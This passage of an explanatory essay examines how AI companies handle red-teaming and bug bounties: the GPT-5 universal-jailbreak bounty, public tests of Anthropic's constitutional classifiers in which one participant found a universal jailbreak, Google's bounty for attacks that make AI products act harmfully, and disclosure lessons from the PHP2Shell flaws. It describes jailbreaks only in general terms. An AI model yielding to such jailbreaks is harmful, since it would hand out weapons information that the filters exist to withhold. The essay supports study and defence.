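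Public red-teaming events are not necessarily independent of the companies either. For GRT-1, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing participants' findings. Cattell told CyberScoop at the time that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

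## Whether bug bounties and disclosure get AI flaws fixed

AI companies also control what outsiders may publish when paying them to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5, which opened in August 2025, is typical.

### How a bounty for a model works

OpenAI set a very narrow scope. Testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a fresh chat. False legal advice, prejudice and most other failures from the GRT exercises did not count.

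OpenAI invited some testers and chose others from applicants with experience in red teaming, security or biology. It offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them all with several prompts. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. OpenAI had good reason to require secrecy, since a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But because of the agreement, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI fixed what the testers reported.

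Anthropic has published more. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's prompts and answers for information about such weapons. In the first test, 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours on the filters and found no universal jailbreak. That version also refused many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a more lenient one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The public test may have turned up a universal jailbreak because more people took part, because the filters were more lenient, or both.

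That May, Anthropic updated the filters again and offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. This resembles the cycle Elazari recommends for software, where outsiders find a flaw, the company changes its product and outsiders test it again. These steps do not prove that the winning jailbreak, or a slight variation on it, stopped working.

Google left jailbreaks out of the AI bug bounty it launched in October 2025. The bounty pays up to $30,000 for attacks that make an AI product do something harmful, such as unlocking a door or sending someone's email to a stranger. These are the flaws that most resemble ordinary vulnerabilities. Google doesn't pay for reports of harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice. It asks people to submit those through the product's feedback button, arguing that its staff need to study many such reports together.

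### Reports with nowhere to go

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a way to handle the flaws that these bounties exclude. Its co-authors include the lawyer Amit Elazari, but not her sister Keren. Amit had previously campaigned for better legal protection for hackers in ordinary bounties.

The paper first recommends a standard report in which testers name the model and version, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and say which of the developer's policies it breaks. A good form could have saved both sides a lot of work at GRT-2, where most reports lacked evidence.

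The second proposal deals with flaws that several companies share. A jailbreak written for one chatbot often works on others, and many businesses build products on the same model, so a tester who reports a flaw to only one developer leaves the rest exposed. Longpre and colleagues want a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. This would also give more people a working jailbreak before anyone had fixed the flaw.

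They also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. AI companies usually forbid customers to bypass safeguards, so a researcher who bypasses one to report a problem can lose their account. A bounty programme may protect invited participants, but not a doctor who happens to find a flaw outside its scope.

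None of these measures forces a developer to fix a flaw. Safe harbour and a standard form make flaws easier to report, and routing the reports to companies makes it harder for them to say they didn't know, but the developer still decides whether a fix is worth the cost of retraining.

### Elazari on finding and patching

Elazari's comments on fixing flaws are about ordinary software. In an interview that Illumio published in 2026, she said that AI models are very good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits but "not necessarily as good at patching". She thought this was widening the gap between attackers and defenders.

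She attributes this to training. A model can test an exploit by running it, and the immediate result gives training a clear success to reward. Training a model to make code more secure is much harder, she said. This is plausible, because a good patch must block every version of the attack without breaking anything else, and no single test can establish that.

In BountyBench, a 2025 test, Zhang, Ji and colleagues gave AI agents 40 real bugs that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. The best agents patched 90% of the bugs when told what was wrong, while the highest exploitation rate was 67.5%. The best agent found only 12.5% of the bugs without being told about them. A patch counted as successful if it stopped a known exploit and the software still passed its tests, so some patches may have left other ways to attack the software.

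The figure for finding bugs is also out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026. All of them completed its basic vulnerability research tasks, whereas 55% of models had failed a year earlier. Half could write a working exploit on their own. According to Resilient Cyber, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, said current models were already better than he was at finding vulnerabilities.

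Better bug-finding can also help defenders. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that this makes it easier to train models to write secure code, presumably because one model can attack the code another writes.

Mathematical proof offers an even clearer signal, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects a model's proof that a program has some security property. The model can learn from that result much as it learns from running an exploit. Elazari's reason may therefore describe only a temporary advantage for attackers.

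Such a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, for example that a program cannot crash with a memory error. Nobody knows how to state "gives safe medical advice" that precisely, so the method does not yet help much with flaws in a model's answers.

Elazari's other argument holds up better. She said nobody has solved the problem of getting patches into all the different systems that need them. As evidence, she cited a list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. She said "under 30%" of them had been patched.

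She gave no source for the figure, and the list can't confirm it because it does not record who has installed which patch. CISA adds a flaw only when there is clear guidance on what to do about it, usually a patch from the vendor, so she probably meant that organisations had not installed available patches. If she is even roughly right, models that write better patches will not solve most of the problem.

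### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and a small group of volunteers and paid contractors looks after its security. On 21 October 2026 they released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one flaw, a request that reached its memory limit at the wrong point could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as valid.

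A PHP developer had noticed signs of this problem in 2024 while fixing another bug from an outside audit, but nobody found a way to exploit it at the time. The security team considered several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

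AI helped end the delay by showing how dangerous the flaw was. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. It had used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's description of its programme for securing open-source software. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The Foundation then made the fix its top priority.

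This strongly supports Elazari's view that people sometimes have to demonstrate a threat before anyone solves it. PHP's developers had known about the problem for about two years before outsiders with a working exploit got it fixed in ten weeks. It also supports her claim about patching. Calif found the attack in 12 days, but the fix took 71, though some of that time went into preparing the release with other companies.

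The secrecy failed on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, so PHP released the fixes a day early. Daniel Scherzer, who works on PHP's security, submitted the code at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that some website owners shut down their sites as a precaution.

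*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the numbers spread. The details may have leaked privately, or someone may have found the flaw independently. Independent discovery is quite plausible, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all found the same problem within two weeks of each other.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attacks increased soon after the fixes came out. This is a familiar problem, because a patch shows attackers which code was faulty, and AI can help them write an exploit faster. Arghire adds that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

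The damage seems to have been serious for a few victims but limited overall. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't prove that it had, because the shutdowns and rapid patching may have prevented others.

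The first repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from the earlier fix for PHP2Shell. A test that only reran the original exploit could have missed that flaw.

### Disclosure when attackers have AI

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, assuming few others will find it in the meantime. The PHP case weakens that assumption. If several teams with similar models can find the same flaw within days, an attacker probably can too, which makes each extra week of secrecy riskier.

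Publishing sooner might not have been better, because PHP had no safe fix in August and website owners could have done little except switch off their sites. A stronger lesson is that maintainers should fix suspicious flaws before anyone has a working exploit. PHP's security team now plans to decide by majority, which should help with the kind of deadlock that delayed this fix.

Maintainers also have to decide whom to tell. OpenAI worked with Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the announcement, but each additional organisation increases the risk of a leak. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, which lets maintainers choose who learns of a flaw first. The plan covers flaws that AI finds in other people's software, not flaws in OpenAI's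 own models.

PHP2Shell was also unusual. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had apparently used only 14 of them, or 1.3%, The Next Web reports. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck calls AI discovery "overhyped" on the evidence so far. The figure could mean that attackers prefer easier methods, as Elazari says, or that friendly researchers are getting to the flaws first. It is also weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

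### Whether human hackers are still needed

Gal Nagli earned more than $1 million from bug bounties and now runs an AI hacking tool for Wiz. In Calcalist's *Wiz's AI hacker hunter*, he says he used to wake up hoping to find a vulnerability by hand, but now the AI notifies him that it has broken in. He adds that AI still hallucinates and that using it well takes deep expertise. Because Wiz sells the tool, he has more interest in saying that it works than in admitting that it makes mistakes.

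Those mistakes burden whoever receives the reports. Nagli describes people asking a model for 100 vulnerabilities and submitting them all for rewards, leaving companies to spend days filtering out the ones that do not exist. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty to remove the incentive for such reports.

PHP still accepts reports written with AI if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. Daubois (2026) reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that from July to mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven closed reports per published vulnerability, though not all of those reports came from AI. Daubois writes that a false report of a crash takes as long to rule out as a real bug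 takes to confirm.

The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. PHP also needed more staff. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the Foundation hired Scherzer for a short period to work on reported problems that were not vulnerabilities but still worth fixing.

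For ordinary software, then, the shortage is shifting from people who can find bugs to people who can judge and repair them. A bounty that pays only for discovery does not address this and can make it worse. Friendly hackers would help more by sending a small, reproducible example and perhaps a tested patch. The shortage also gives companies more reason to follow Elazari's suggestion and hire hackers as well as pay them bounties, because an employee can stay to finish the repair.

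Human testers are in a stronger position when looking for flaws in AI models. A program can detect that a server has crashed, but it took someone who knew Oklahoma's history to notice what a chatbot had left out about William H. Murray. AI can generate millions of test questions and another model can grade the answers, but Elazari's objection to AI checking AI applies here because both models may be missing the same facts.
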